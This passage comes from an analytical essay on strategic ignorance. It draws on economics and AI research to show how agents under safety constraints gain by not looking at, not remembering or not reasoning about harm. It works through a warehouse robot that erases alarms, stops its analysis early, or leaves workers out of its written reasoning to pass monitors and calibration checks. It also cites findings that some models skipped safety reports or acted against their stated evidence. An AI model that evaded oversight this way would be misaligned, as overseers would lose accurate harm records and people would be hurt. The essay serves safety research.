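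Their model is a POMDP in which the reward function and the agent both receive only an observation of the state. Another variable describes how the relevant features of the world appear in that observation. The agent tampers if it pushes this relationship outside the range the designer intended. In their example, an agent on a grid earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square. They compare this to taping a small picture to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four visible squares with fakes and walking to the goal.

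Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may have an instrumental goal" to tamper, meaning that tampering can be a means to more reward. Their method can't support a stronger claim, because it traces possible causes of reward in a diagram, which can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present.

The warehouse robot isn't tampering under their definition, which allows ordinary changes in the reward function's input, such as those that occur when an agent turns its head. The designer also allowed the robot to leave the optional camera off, so a rule against tampering wouldn't prevent it. The robot's task is also easier than that of the diamond collector, which has to forge visible diamonds because an empty view earns no reward. The robot is penalized for collisions it sees, so it does best by seeing nothing.

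Everitt and colleagues note that sharing an observation with the reward function can discourage an agent from tampering with it, because the agent may need the information for its own decisions. This restraint disappears if the agent and the reward function use separate observations. The warehouse robot shares its camera with the company, but under a budget of 0.05 it has no use for the pictures, so the restraint has no effect.

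One of the solutions they analyse, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still believe, correctly, that no diamond is there. Applied to costs, this would charge the warehouse robot 0.2 units for each blind drive, because it believes the probability of harm is 0.2. Like the linear penalty on belief, this charge doesn't reward ignorance, as long as the belief is accurate and the company can read it.

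Everitt and colleagues add that a reward function that rewards an agent only when the task is clearly complete can encourage the agent to reveal what it has done. A constraint that penalizes the agent only when harm has clearly occurred has the opposite effect.

Both papers predate present systems, and neither is evidence about how those systems behave. The cleaning robot was a thought experiment, and the 2019 analysis rests on diagrams and small grid examples. In the 2021 revision of that analysis, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but they expected the problem to become more common as agents became more capable.

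### Liability and learning about risk

Economists analysed the same choice for firms much earlier. A company that makes a dangerous product can study the danger or not, and the law determines what it pays in either case. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether liability gives people who may injure others enough reason to learn about the risk.

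Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his results and extend the model. In their version, a potential injurer spends an amount $x$ on precautions, and an accident then happens with probability $\rho(x)$. The damage is $d_S$ if the activity is relatively safe and $d_D$ if it is dangerous. The injurer knows the probabilities $\theta_S$ and $\theta_D$ of the two cases and can learn at no cost which one applies. For each case $i$, the total expected cost is $a_i(x)=x+\rho(x)d_i$. An uninformed injurer has to choose one level of precaution $\bar x$ for both cases, whereas an informed one can choose the best level $x_i$ for each. Learning therefore saves

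$$\sum_i\theta_i\big[a_i(\bar x)-a_i(x_i)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

This is Good's argument again, since the informed injurer could still have spent $\bar x$. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, so they bear this whole cost themselves. Shavell found that strict liability leads to the socially optimal amount of both learning and care. In his model, an injurer declines to investigate only when investigating would cost more than it saves.

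A negligence rule makes injurers pay only if they took too little care. Shavell concluded that its effect on learning depends partly on whether liability is based on the decision to become informed or only on the level of care. In a separate 1992 paper, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence gives injurers too much reason to learn, because those who meet the standard of care avoid liability altogether.

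Shavell's result for strict liability depends on the assumption that investigating a risk doesn't make a lawsuit or a fine more likely. That assumption fails for the warehouse robot. In Shavell's model, where it holds, the law works like a true-state cost, or a fixed fraction of one, so an agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

Insurance can give people another reason not to learn, unrelated to detection. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that learning about a risk can leave risk-averse people worse off when they can buy liability insurance. Suppose someone would pay 32 in total for precautions and insurance if they stayed uninformed. If they investigated first, they would pay 10 if the activity was safe and 50 if it was dangerous, with equal probability. Learning lowers the average cost to 30 but makes the cost uncertain, and a sufficiently risk-averse person would rather pay the certain 32.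 An agent that cares only about expected reward wouldn't have this motive.

Insurers often bear the cost of liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies which found that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside company directors had to do so in only thirteen cases in twenty-five years. They also note that insurers can raise a policyholder's premium after a bad year, so insurance doesn't entirely remove the law's incentives.

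### Environmental self-audits

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, dropped Shavell's assumption. They studied firms that audit their own compliance with environmental law. An audit leaves records and may prompt an employee to inform the authorities, so a firm that audits itself is more likely to get caught.

In this model, a firm doesn't know how much harm it is causing or how, and it can't fix a problem it hasn't investigated. An investigation costs $i$ and reveals both. The firm then decides whether to fix the problem at cost $c$ or leave it and risk a fine $F$. The regulator finds an unfixed problem with probability $q_1$ if the firm has investigated and with a lower probability $q_0$ if it hasn't.

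To persuade an informed firm to fix every problem that is worth fixing, the regulator sets the fine so that $q_1F$ equals the harm. The firm then investigates only if

$$i\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[q_0F-c\,;\ \text{worth fixing}\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[(q_1-q_0)F\,;\ \text{not worth fixing}\big],$$

where each expectation counts only the problems named after the semicolon. For society as a whole, investigating is worthwhile whenever $i$ is at most the expected value of harm minus $c$ over the problems worth fixing. The firm's threshold is lower for two reasons. If a problem is too expensive to fix, investigating only raises the firm's chance of a fine. If a problem is worth fixing, the firm saves only the fine it would have expected in ignorance, and that is less than the harm.

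One of Pfaff and Sanchirico's examples uses detection probabilities of 30% and 15%. Suppose the harm is 100, a figure invented here, and investigating is free. The fine has to be about 333, and a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay 0.15 × 333 = 50.

| Cost of fixing the problem | Firm pays if it investigates | Firm pays if it doesn't | Gain to society from investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
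| 30 | 30 (fixes it) | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 (fixes it) | 50 | 40 |
| 120 | 100 (leaves it and risks the fine) | 50 | 0 |

If the firm considers the three repair costs equally likely, it expects to pay about 63 if it investigates and 50 if it doesn't. It therefore turns down a free investigation that would be worth about 37 to society.

A negligence rule only partly helps. It imposes no fine for a problem that isn't worth fixing, so both amounts in the last row become zero. The firm now expects to pay 30 if it investigates and about 33 if it doesn't, so it would investigate if doing so were free, but not if it cost 5.

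Pfaff and Sanchirico's main real example is the Coors Brewing Company. During a costly review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, the company discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although it would never have known of the violations otherwise. The case shows that an audit can expose a firm to a fine, but not how many audits other firms have skipped to avoid one. Much of the testimony that Pfaff and Sanchirico quote comes from commentators describing the fears of companies, which had an interest in winning legal protection.

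Many legislatures found the complaint convincing, and by 2000, 21 states had created some form of audit privilege. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes these laws as protecting confidential documents from a regular audit programme against discovery and use as evidence in court. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be a camera whose pictures the company may not use. The robot would no longer incur any cost by looking, but under a budget of 0.05 it would also have no reason to act on what it saw, and would keep hitting people on one trip in five.

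The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered lower fines to firms that disclosed and corrected their violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico's 2004 study found that the policy encouraged firms to look for and report violations, but that the violations they reported were minor compared with those the agency's inspections uncovered.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's preferred benchmark is to fine a firm more heavily if it hasn't investigated, so that the expected fine equals the harm either way. In the example above, the fine would be 333 for a firm that had investigated and 667 for one that hadn't. A firm that hadn't investigated would then expect to pay 100, and investigating would save the firm 37, the same amount it saves society. A regulator can rarely tell whether a firm has investigated, but the company that runs the warehouse robot can check whether the camera was on. If the camera was off,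 the company could count each recorded collision ten times. This would raise the recorded harm of blind driving to 0.2, which is over the budget.

If the regulator has no such log, they suggest basing the fine on how the violation came to light. In their example, 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught with a revealing document, compared with 20% of the caught firms that didn't investigate. The regulator can then set a low fine when it has found a document and a high one when it hasn't. Both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm if the fine is four-thirds of the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one. They describe the lower fine as "one-third of the harm", but an investigating firm would then expect to pay only 79% of the harm.

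The usual rule in criminal law discourages firms from looking for harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that EPA criminal policy punished a firm more severely if it knew about a harm and failed to fix it. They propose an "inverse negligence" rule that adds a fine for harms the firm would have fixed if it had known about them.

### Product tests and the meaning of silence

Laws that make firms publish what they know can have a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) point out that disclosure requirements, and liability for failing to disclose, reduce a firm's incentive to research and test its products for risks. Such liability has been an issue in lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco.

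*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that sellers who can test the quality of their own products will test and disclose the results unless disclosure is mandatory.

In an invented example, a product is worth 10 to buyers if it is good and 4 if it is bad, and both are equally likely. A test costs the seller 0.1, and the seller can prove the result. If the law requires disclosure and sellers obey it, buyers can infer that a seller who says nothing hasn't tested, so they pay the average value of 7. A seller who tests gets 10 or 4, which also averages 7, but has to pay for the test, so sellers make more by not testing.

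If disclosure is voluntary, silence no longer shows that a seller doesn't know its product's quality. Suppose buyers still paid 7 to a silent seller. Sellers could then test in secret, announce good results and hide bad ones, for an average of 8.5 before the cost of the test. Buyers would come to expect this and treat silence as a sign of a bad product, worth 4. A seller that hadn't tested would also get only 4, so it does better to test and disclose.

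In this example, sellers test because buyers assume the worst about a missing result. A budget on recorded harm instead counts a missing record as zero harm, so the robot gains by leaving the record blank.

Testing can also be excessive. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of the thing sold from mere foreknowledge, which has no social value. In his model, people have too much reason to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary. Requiring sellers to disclose what they learn is socially desirable, but buyers may need to be allowed to keep silent, because otherwise they might not seek information that would benefit society.

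## Agents that fail to infer what they have seen

A company can stop the warehouse robot from leaving its camera off by wiring the camera to run on every trip. The robot then receives a picture of every worker in the aisle, but under a belief limit it gets as much reward by not recognising them as it did by not looking, because its belief stays at 0.2. Unlike an ideal Bayesian agent, an agent with limited memory, limited time to think or trainable reasoning can keep its belief at 0.2 even after receiving a clear picture of a worker.

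### Why an ideal agent can't choose its conclusions

Bayes' rule determines what an ideal agent believes after each observation, so the agent can only choose what to observe. Because the beliefs it could end up with average out to its initial belief, it can't expect any observation to move its belief in the direction it prefers.

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, applies this to people who want to believe something whether or not it is true. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that a reader who picks books this way already expects one-sided facts, so those facts support the belief only if they are more impressive than she expected, and count against it if they are less impressive. Asking a friend to speak up only if you are popular fails for a similar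 reason, since silence then means that you aren't. Likewise, if a robot that stored only pictures of empty aisles found no picture, it would have to conclude that someone was there.

This argument holds only for an agent that knows how its evidence was selected and works out everything the evidence implies. Salow sets aside people who lose information and people who exploit known flaws in their own reasoning. He also leaves open whether someone could bias an "armchair inquiry", in which they gather no new evidence and only work out what their existing evidence already supported. Real agents forget, reason badly and stop thinking before they have finished, so in effect they can choose their conclusions as well as their observations. They don't have to intend this, because if training reinforces whatever led to a high reward, it will reinforce a lapse that kept a high-reward action available.

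### Dropping evidence from memory

Suppose a perfect camera raises an alarm when someone is in the aisle and does nothing otherwise, and the robot can erase the alarm before it decides where to drive. If it erases a fraction $f$ of alarms and knows that it does, its belief when it finds no alarm in memory is

$$\frac{pf}{(1-p)+pf},$$

where $p$ is the initial probability of a worker. With $p=0.2$, this belief never exceeds 0.2. The robot can therefore erase every alarm, take the aisle on every trip and stay within a tolerance of 0.25, as if the camera had been off.

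Erasing can also earn the robot more than not looking, because it chooses what to erase after seeing the camera's result. With $p=0.3$, a robot that doesn't look earns 4, and one that remembers every alarm earns 8.2. A robot with a perfect camera earns 9.6 if it erases seven of every nine alarms. Its camera then works like a sensor that detects only two of every nine workers, which is the sensor that earns the most under a belief limit.

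A robot that wrongly assumes its memory is complete can do even better. When it finds no alarm in its memory, it concludes that the aisle is certainly empty, so it meets the safety constraint even when the tolerance is zero.

People also seem to forget selectively. The economist Florian Zimmermann, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The dynamics of motivated beliefs* (2020), reports that participants in his experiment recalled negative feedback significantly less accurately than positive feedback. They also appeared to suppress memories of the IQ test itself.

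Language models have a limited context, the text they can take into account at one time. During a long task, an agent has to delete or summarise earlier material to make room. In *Memory as Action*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) made deletion one of the actions the agent learns. The agent can remove chosen parts of its history and replace them with a note it writes. A run earns a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and −0.1 if the agent breaks an operating limit, such as the maximum length of the context. The training method gives the deletions in a run the same credit as the steps that carried out the task. Their larger model matched the accuracy of models 16 times its size while using about half the average context length.

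Other projects train memory in similar ways. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes a summary when its context is nearly full, then continues from that summary. Reinforcement learning trains the agent both to write the summary and to do the task. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains agents to decide what to keep or discard.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a safety constraint, and their agents had ordinary reasons to delete text. But if a constraint counted only the harm still visible in the agent's context, runs in which the agent had deleted the evidence would receive higher reward, and the same training would make such deletions more common. Their system does record each deletion in the context, so an agent that reasoned well could notice the gap and try to infer what had been there.

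But agents can also forget instructions when they have no incentive to. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program and were given three rules: not to copy the program, use the internet or wrap the original. On average, an agent's first summary omitted about one rule, and its tenth omitted about two. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules appeared only in the original instructions. In real sessions with users, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A missing warning is therefore weak evidence that the agent had an incentive to forget it, unless the agent keeps similar information that doesn't affect its reward.

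### Ending deliberation early

Evidence can be in memory without having affected the agent's belief. To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers, and the robot has to process it before it can recognise a person. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, point out that evidence may be available in a form that hides what matters. They count changing that form as an action, alongside searching for more evidence and running a test. An agent following their rule chooses the step $e$ that maximises

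$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(I_e)\big]-c(e),$$

where $I_e$ is the evidence after the step, $V$ is the expected value of the decision the agent will then make, and $c(e)$ is the cost of the step. One of the options is to commit now, which costs nothing and leaves the evidence unchanged.

Liu and colleagues want agents to check that their evidence is ready before acting. Under a belief limit, the same rule can make an agent stop analysing its evidence too soon, because $V$ depends on which actions the limit will allow. If the robot starts at 0.2 with a tolerance of 0.25, analysing the picture can only stop it from using the aisle, so it doesn't analyse the picture, even if doing so would take no resources.

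When the initial probability is 0.3, the robot has to do some analysis to get permission to use the aisle, but it can choose when to stop. Suppose it has a quick method that is right 80% of the time and a slow one that is never wrong, and there is no penalty for using either.

| Analysis | Trips through the aisle | Average harm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick method only | 62% | 0.06 | 7.72 |
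| Slow method every time | 70% | 0 | 8.2 |
| Slow method only if the quick one reports a worker | 76% | 0.06 | 8.56 |

The robot earns the most reward by double-checking the quick method only when it reports a worker. The slow method then corrects every false alarm, but it is never used when the quick method has missed a worker.

Salow accepts that stopping rules can make people more likely to get the support they want for a belief, even though the inquiry isn't biased on average. For example, someone who cares only about having at least 90% support can keep inquiring until the support reaches 90% and then stop.

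### Leaving harm out of the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A company could read this text and penalize the agent for any harm it mentions, using the agent's own reasoning as the record of harm.

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera is always on and never wrong. The company charges one unit when the robot hits someone whose presence it has stated in its reasoning, and sets a budget of 0.05 per trip. When someone is in the aisle, the reasoning says so with probability $u$. A robot that always takes the aisle then has an expected charge of

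$$0.2\times u\times 1=0.2u ,$$

which is within the budget once $u$ is at most 0.25. The robot still hits someone on one trip in five.

If $u$ is higher, the robot can take the aisle whenever its reasoning doesn't mention a worker, and use its budget to drive past some of the workers its reasoning does mention.

| Probability $u$ of stating that a worker is there | True harm | Charged harm | Reward |
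|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |

Training can lower $u$ without changing what the robot does. Suppose the penalty weight is 6, the level at which the earlier robot settled. With someone in the aisle, the robot scores 4 if it takes the detour, 4 if it mentions the worker in its reasoning and drives through, and 10 if it drives through without mentioning anyone. Taking the detour reduces the robot's reward by 6, but leaving the worker out of its reasoning would reduce it only if writing about the worker helped the robot with its task.

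A log showing that the camera was on wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone would have to compare the pictures with the agent's reasoning. A company that did this routinely could penalize the agent for the harm shown in the pictures instead of the harm it recognized.

A limit on the robot's stated probability has a similar weakness. If the company forbids the aisle whenever the stated probability exceeds 0.25, the robot earns the most by stating 0.2 on every trip. Calibration, a common test, compares stated probabilities with how often the event happens. The robot would pass perfectly, because a worker is in the aisle on exactly 20% of trips.

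### Training that distorts reasoning

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how a model reasons when its instructions conflict with what training has rewarded. They looked for motivated reasoning, which means working towards a desired conclusion by stressing the reasons for it and playing down those against it.

They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, in five separate settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In two others, it recommended either a safe option or a gamble, and they rewarded the safe option in one and the gamble in the other. In the last two, it recommended either a smaller immediate payoff or a larger delayed one, and they rewarded a different choice in each. Each setting had about 230 to 240 training examples and about 60 test examples.

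In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every example, reasoning before it answered, and learned from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The score rewarded the target behaviour and penalised responses in the wrong format. It did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning.

They then tested the model with a "constitution", a list of principles in its instructions that called for the opposite behaviour. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs was given principles that favoured long-term benefit. In one response it chose the immediate payoff anyway and played down the value of waiting, saying "I may not even need it in a year".

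A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the constitution, the request and the reasoning, and rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the two researchers rated 50 responses from the eighth round of the setting with immediate payoffs. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When the researchers grouped the ratings into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80.

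As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less and Gemini rated more of their reasoning as motivated. This happened in all five settings. It happened whether the model was trained to be cautious or to gamble, so it doesn't depend on the trained behaviour being harmful.

Outside the harmful-request setting, the main tests asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which may encourage it to justify that answer. When Howe and Carroll instead told the models simply to follow the constitution, compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still fell during training and motivated reasoning still increased.

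Motivated reasoning also persuaded small monitoring models to approve some answers that they had correctly rejected when they saw the answers alone.

The study supports the third route only by analogy. The models faced a conflict between past training and current instructions, and no constraint penalized them for what they stated. Howe and Carroll measured how the models argued for their answers, not how often they left out a fact they had seen, so the results give no estimate of $u$. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and reported no error bars. They doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on data that conflict with its later instructions, and they don't know what a small share of such data would do.

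The study shows that written reasoning can become distorted when training rewards only the answer. Howe and Carroll also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that directly penalising what models write in their reasoning can teach them to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

### What a model registers and what it writes

If the robot's reasoning doesn't mention a worker, the robot may have failed to recognise the worker, or may have registered the worker internally but left this out. The penalty for stated harm is the same in both cases. Howe and Carroll similarly distinguish between whether reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, which makes it faithful, and whether that process was distorted. A model can give a faithful account of a distorted process.

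Some evidence suggests that models retain information they don't mention. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one answer. They then trained classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. When the written reasoning never mentioned the hint, a probe applied at the end of the reasoning could often still identify the hinted answer, with over 86% accuracy for two of the models. Before a model wrote any reasoning, other probes could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as a monitoring model that read the full reasoning.

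A model may not act on an internal belief even when that belief is accurate. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in simple grid worlds often represented the relevant facts more reliably than their behaviour suggested. Changes in an agent's beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in its preferred action. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office tasks and found that the agents often wrote down that an action would harm someone and then took it anyway.

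A company could penalise the robot for harm based on what a probe detects in its internal activity, rather than on what appears in its reasoning. The calculation would stay the same, with $u$ now the probability that the probe detects the robot's recognition of a worker. But training with this penalty could lower $u$ by changing the robot's internal activity in ways the probe misses. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested their probes on models that had never been trained against them, so their accuracy figures may not hold for a robot trained this way.

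## Tests of whether people and language models avoid looking

Someone who leaves a warning unread may be avoiding it, but they may also be saving effort or not care what it contains. Economists have designed experiments that tell these explanations apart in people, and researchers have recently run related tests on language models. Most of the failures they recorded in models had some cause other than a benefit from not knowing. Some models didn't look because looking itself had a drawback or because nothing pointed them to the evidence, and others saw the evidence and went ahead anyway. Just one of these experiments gave models a rule that restricted them only if they looked. Under that rule, one of the four models tested looked much less often.

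### People who can keep the harm out of sight

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, used a simple dictator game, in which one player decides what both receive. That player can take 6 dollars and leave the other 1 dollar, or choose 5 dollars for each. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that most people choose the even split when they can see these payoffs.

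In another version, the deciding player knows which option pays them 6 dollars and which pays them 5, but not what the other player would get. The other player gets 1 dollar under one option and 5 under the other, with equal odds of which is which. The deciding player can click to find out for free. Dana and colleagues found that players were significantly less generous when they could leave the consequences uncertain.

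A short calculation shows why indifference can't explain this. Suppose a player values each dollar that goes to the other player at a fraction $w$ of a dollar of their own. Without looking, either option gives the other player 3 dollars on average, so the deciding player takes the 6. Looking changes the decision only if the 6-dollar option turns out to be the harmful one, which happens half the time. The player then prefers the even split if $5+5w$ is greater than $6+w$. Looking is therefore worth

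$$\tfrac12\max\{0,\;(5+5w)-(6+w)\}=\tfrac12\max\{0,\;4w-1\}.$$

A player with $w$ below 1/4 takes the 6 dollars whatever they learn, so looking doesn't help them. A player with $w$ above 1/4 would share if they knew, so they gain by looking. If people cared only about who gets what, the fraction who decline to look couldn't exceed the fraction who take the 6 dollars when they can see the payoffs, but in repeated experiments it does.

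Some players might still skip the click out of haste, or act to impress the experimenter. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the test with a double-blind procedure and controls for alternative explanations, and confirmed the original findings.

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, ran two experiments that test more directly whether indifference explains why people don't look. In the first, many people revealed the other player's payoffs only after making their decision. Someone who didn't care about the answer, or didn't want to bother clicking, would have had no reason to look afterwards either. In the second, some people paid to remain ignorant, which an indifferent person wouldn't do. Under a belief limit, the warehouse robot would likewise give up as much as 1.2 of its reward per trip to keep the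 camera off.

*Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) explains this avoidance by people's desire to think well of themselves. In its model, people learn about their own character from what they do. Taking the 6 dollars while knowing that it hurts someone is evidence of selfishness, but taking it in ignorance leaves open the possibility that they would have shared if they had known. Some of the model's predictions conflict with the idea that people care only about outcomes, and also with the idea that they care about what others think of them. The paper's experiments and several earlier results supported these predictions.

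A concern for self-image works much like a belief limit. The player can accept a 50% chance of hurting someone, but can no longer comfortably take the money once they are certain. Unlike a belief limit, this concern isn't imposed from outside, so the player can also find other excuses. Marginal Revolution describes a version in which two people choose at the same time and the selfish outcome occurs only if both choose it. Each person was much more likely to choose the selfish option in this version, even though both knew all the payoffs.

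Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could easily find out how their actions affected others, 40% avoided the information. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower in this condition than when participants received the information automatically. It would not have fallen if only indifferent people had declined to look.

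The two figures also give a rough estimate of how many people avoid the answer because it would change what they do. If people who look behave just as they would after receiving the information automatically, about 16 of every 40 avoiders would have been altruistic had someone told them, and the other 24 would have been selfish anyway. So even in experiments designed to detect avoidance, the answer may have made no difference to what more than half of the people who didn't look would have done.

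### How often models open a safety report

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests language models with SAFE, a benchmark of 900 scenarios in which a model decides whether to launch an AI system. In one, the model plays a clinical director responsible for an emergency triage assistant. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns 0. The model can first inspect safety evidence, or skip it and launch immediately. A model that inspects receives a finding and then decides whether to halt, proceed or launch with a partial fix.

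The scenarios combine five fields of work with three probabilities of an issue, four levels of severity, five conditions for inspecting the evidence and three ways of presenting it. The mildest issue is a mislabelled setting that affects nobody, and the most severe is a systematic bias against a protected group. Inspecting deducts 0, 10, 30 or 60 points in four of the conditions. In the fifth, it deducts nothing, but requesting the evidence may trigger a mandatory review that cancels the project. Each model went through every scenario five times.

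These are the inspection rates when the scenario offered the model a named report:

| Model | All scenarios | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of an issue | 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

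Inspection also fell as the price rose, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which inspected almost every time at every price.

How often a model looked didn't predict how it would act on what it found. Although o3 looked least often, it halted in 88% of the cases where it saw a finding that called for a halt. GPT-5.5 halted in 93.8% of such cases and the two Claude models in all of them. In SAFE, then, a model is much more likely to launch a dangerous system because it didn't look than because it ignored what it saw.

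Some of the failures to look had little to do with payoffs. Tafveez took cases in which a model had declined to look through general background records and told the model instead that a named report might exist. The probability, severity and possible finding stayed the same, but 48% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, changed from skipping to inspecting. In those cases, the model hadn't been protecting itself from what it might find. However, he chose cases where the presentation was likely to matter, and across the whole benchmark 74% to 97% of matched scenarios showed no change.

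### Which skips save points

A model told to earn points should sometimes skip a report because it costs too much. To find out when, we need to know how often an issue causes a failure, which the scenarios don't specify. Suppose, as an assumption that is not part of SAFE, that every issue causes a failure unless the model halts, and that systems without issues always succeed. With an issue probability of $p$ and an inspection cost of $c$, launching without looking earns $100(1-p)-150p$ on average. Inspecting, and halting if there is an issue, earns $100(1-p)-c$. Inspection therefore pays whenever

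$$c<150p .$$

| Chance of an issue | Average points without looking | Average points with a free inspection | Inspection pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 90 | 15 points |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 points |
| 70% | −75 | 30 | 105 points |

When the chance of an issue is 10%, a model saves points on average by skipping a report that takes 30 points to inspect, but loses points by skipping one that takes 10. SAFE has twelve combinations of probability and numerical charge for inspection. Inspecting gains points on average in nine of them, makes no difference in one and loses points in two. By this standard, o3 inspected the report far too rarely.

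But the assumption is too strict for SAFE's milder issues, since a mislabelled setting doesn't make a triage system fail. Let $f$ be the probability that an issue causes a failure. Launching with a known issue then earns $100-250f$ on average, which is more than the 0 points for halting if $f$ is below 0.4. Leaving partial fixes aside, inspection is worth

$$p\times\max\{0,\;250f-100\}$$

before its cost. If $f$ is below 0.4, the model would launch whatever it found, so the report has no value and any charge for it is a waste.

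This can explain much of the difference between severity levels. Suppose the two milder levels never justify a halt and the two more serious ones always cause a failure. A model that maximised points would then never give up points to inspect at the milder levels, and would inspect in at least nine of the twelve combinations at the more serious levels. o3 roughly fits this pattern, as it inspected 15% of the time at the mildest level and 89% at the most serious. Opus 4.8 inspected 85% of the time when an issue could only be negligible, which is more than the points justified.

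Tafveez stresses that probability affected the models much less than severity, although almost all of their explanations weighed expected gains against expected losses. The benchmark's design accounts for part of this. Under the same assumptions, raising the probability from 10% to 70% would increase a points-maximising model's inspection rate by only 25 percentage points across the four numerical costs, because half of the severity levels never justify spending points to inspect. The inspection rates of the three models below the ceiling rose by 13 to 21 percentage points. The calculation doesn't explain why o3 inspected slightly less often at 70% than at 40%.

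### A duty that applies only to a model that looks

Saving points doesn't explain all of the skips. In a separate experiment on 50 selected scenarios, Tafveez varied whether looking took 60 points or none, and whether a model that looked and found a concern had to address it before launch. One version of this requirement included a warning that doing so "may delay or cancel the project", and another didn't mention any consequences.

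| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty with possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

When looking was free and created no duty, every model looked every time. All four looked less often when it meant losing 60 points. By the earlier calculation, looking is worth losing 60 points only when an issue is at least 70% likely. If the probabilities were evenly spread, that would be true in one scenario in three, which is close to how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked.

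The duty with the cancellation clause cut o3's inspection rate from 100% to 40%, although looking was still free. Without the clause, o3 inspected 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%. Tafveez concludes that the models were avoiding costs and threats to their payoff, and that the duty to act on evidence generally didn't make them avoid it. He says this weakens the interpretation that they chose strategic ignorance.

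The figures do count against a dislike of duties as such, but the cancellation clause is itself part of a constraint that takes effect through looking. A model that skips the records may launch with the issue in place. A model that finds the same issue may not. If addressing the issue means cancelling, the duty changes the value of a free look to

$$p\,(250f-100).$$

For a serious issue, with $f$ above 0.4, this is the same as the value without the duty, because the model would have halted anyway. For a minor issue, the value is now negative. With $f=0.2$ and $p=0.4$, the model loses 20 points on average by looking, because it may have to give up a launch it would have preferred. The warehouse robot under a belief limit loses reward in the same way when it sees a worker and has to take the detour.

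A threat to the payoff and a motive to avoid knowledge are therefore compatible explanations of what o3 did. The duty without the clause may have deterred o3 less because a model could assume that fixing the issue was quick and the launch would still earn 100 points. Firms have a similar reason when they decline to test their products for fear of what disclosure laws would then require.

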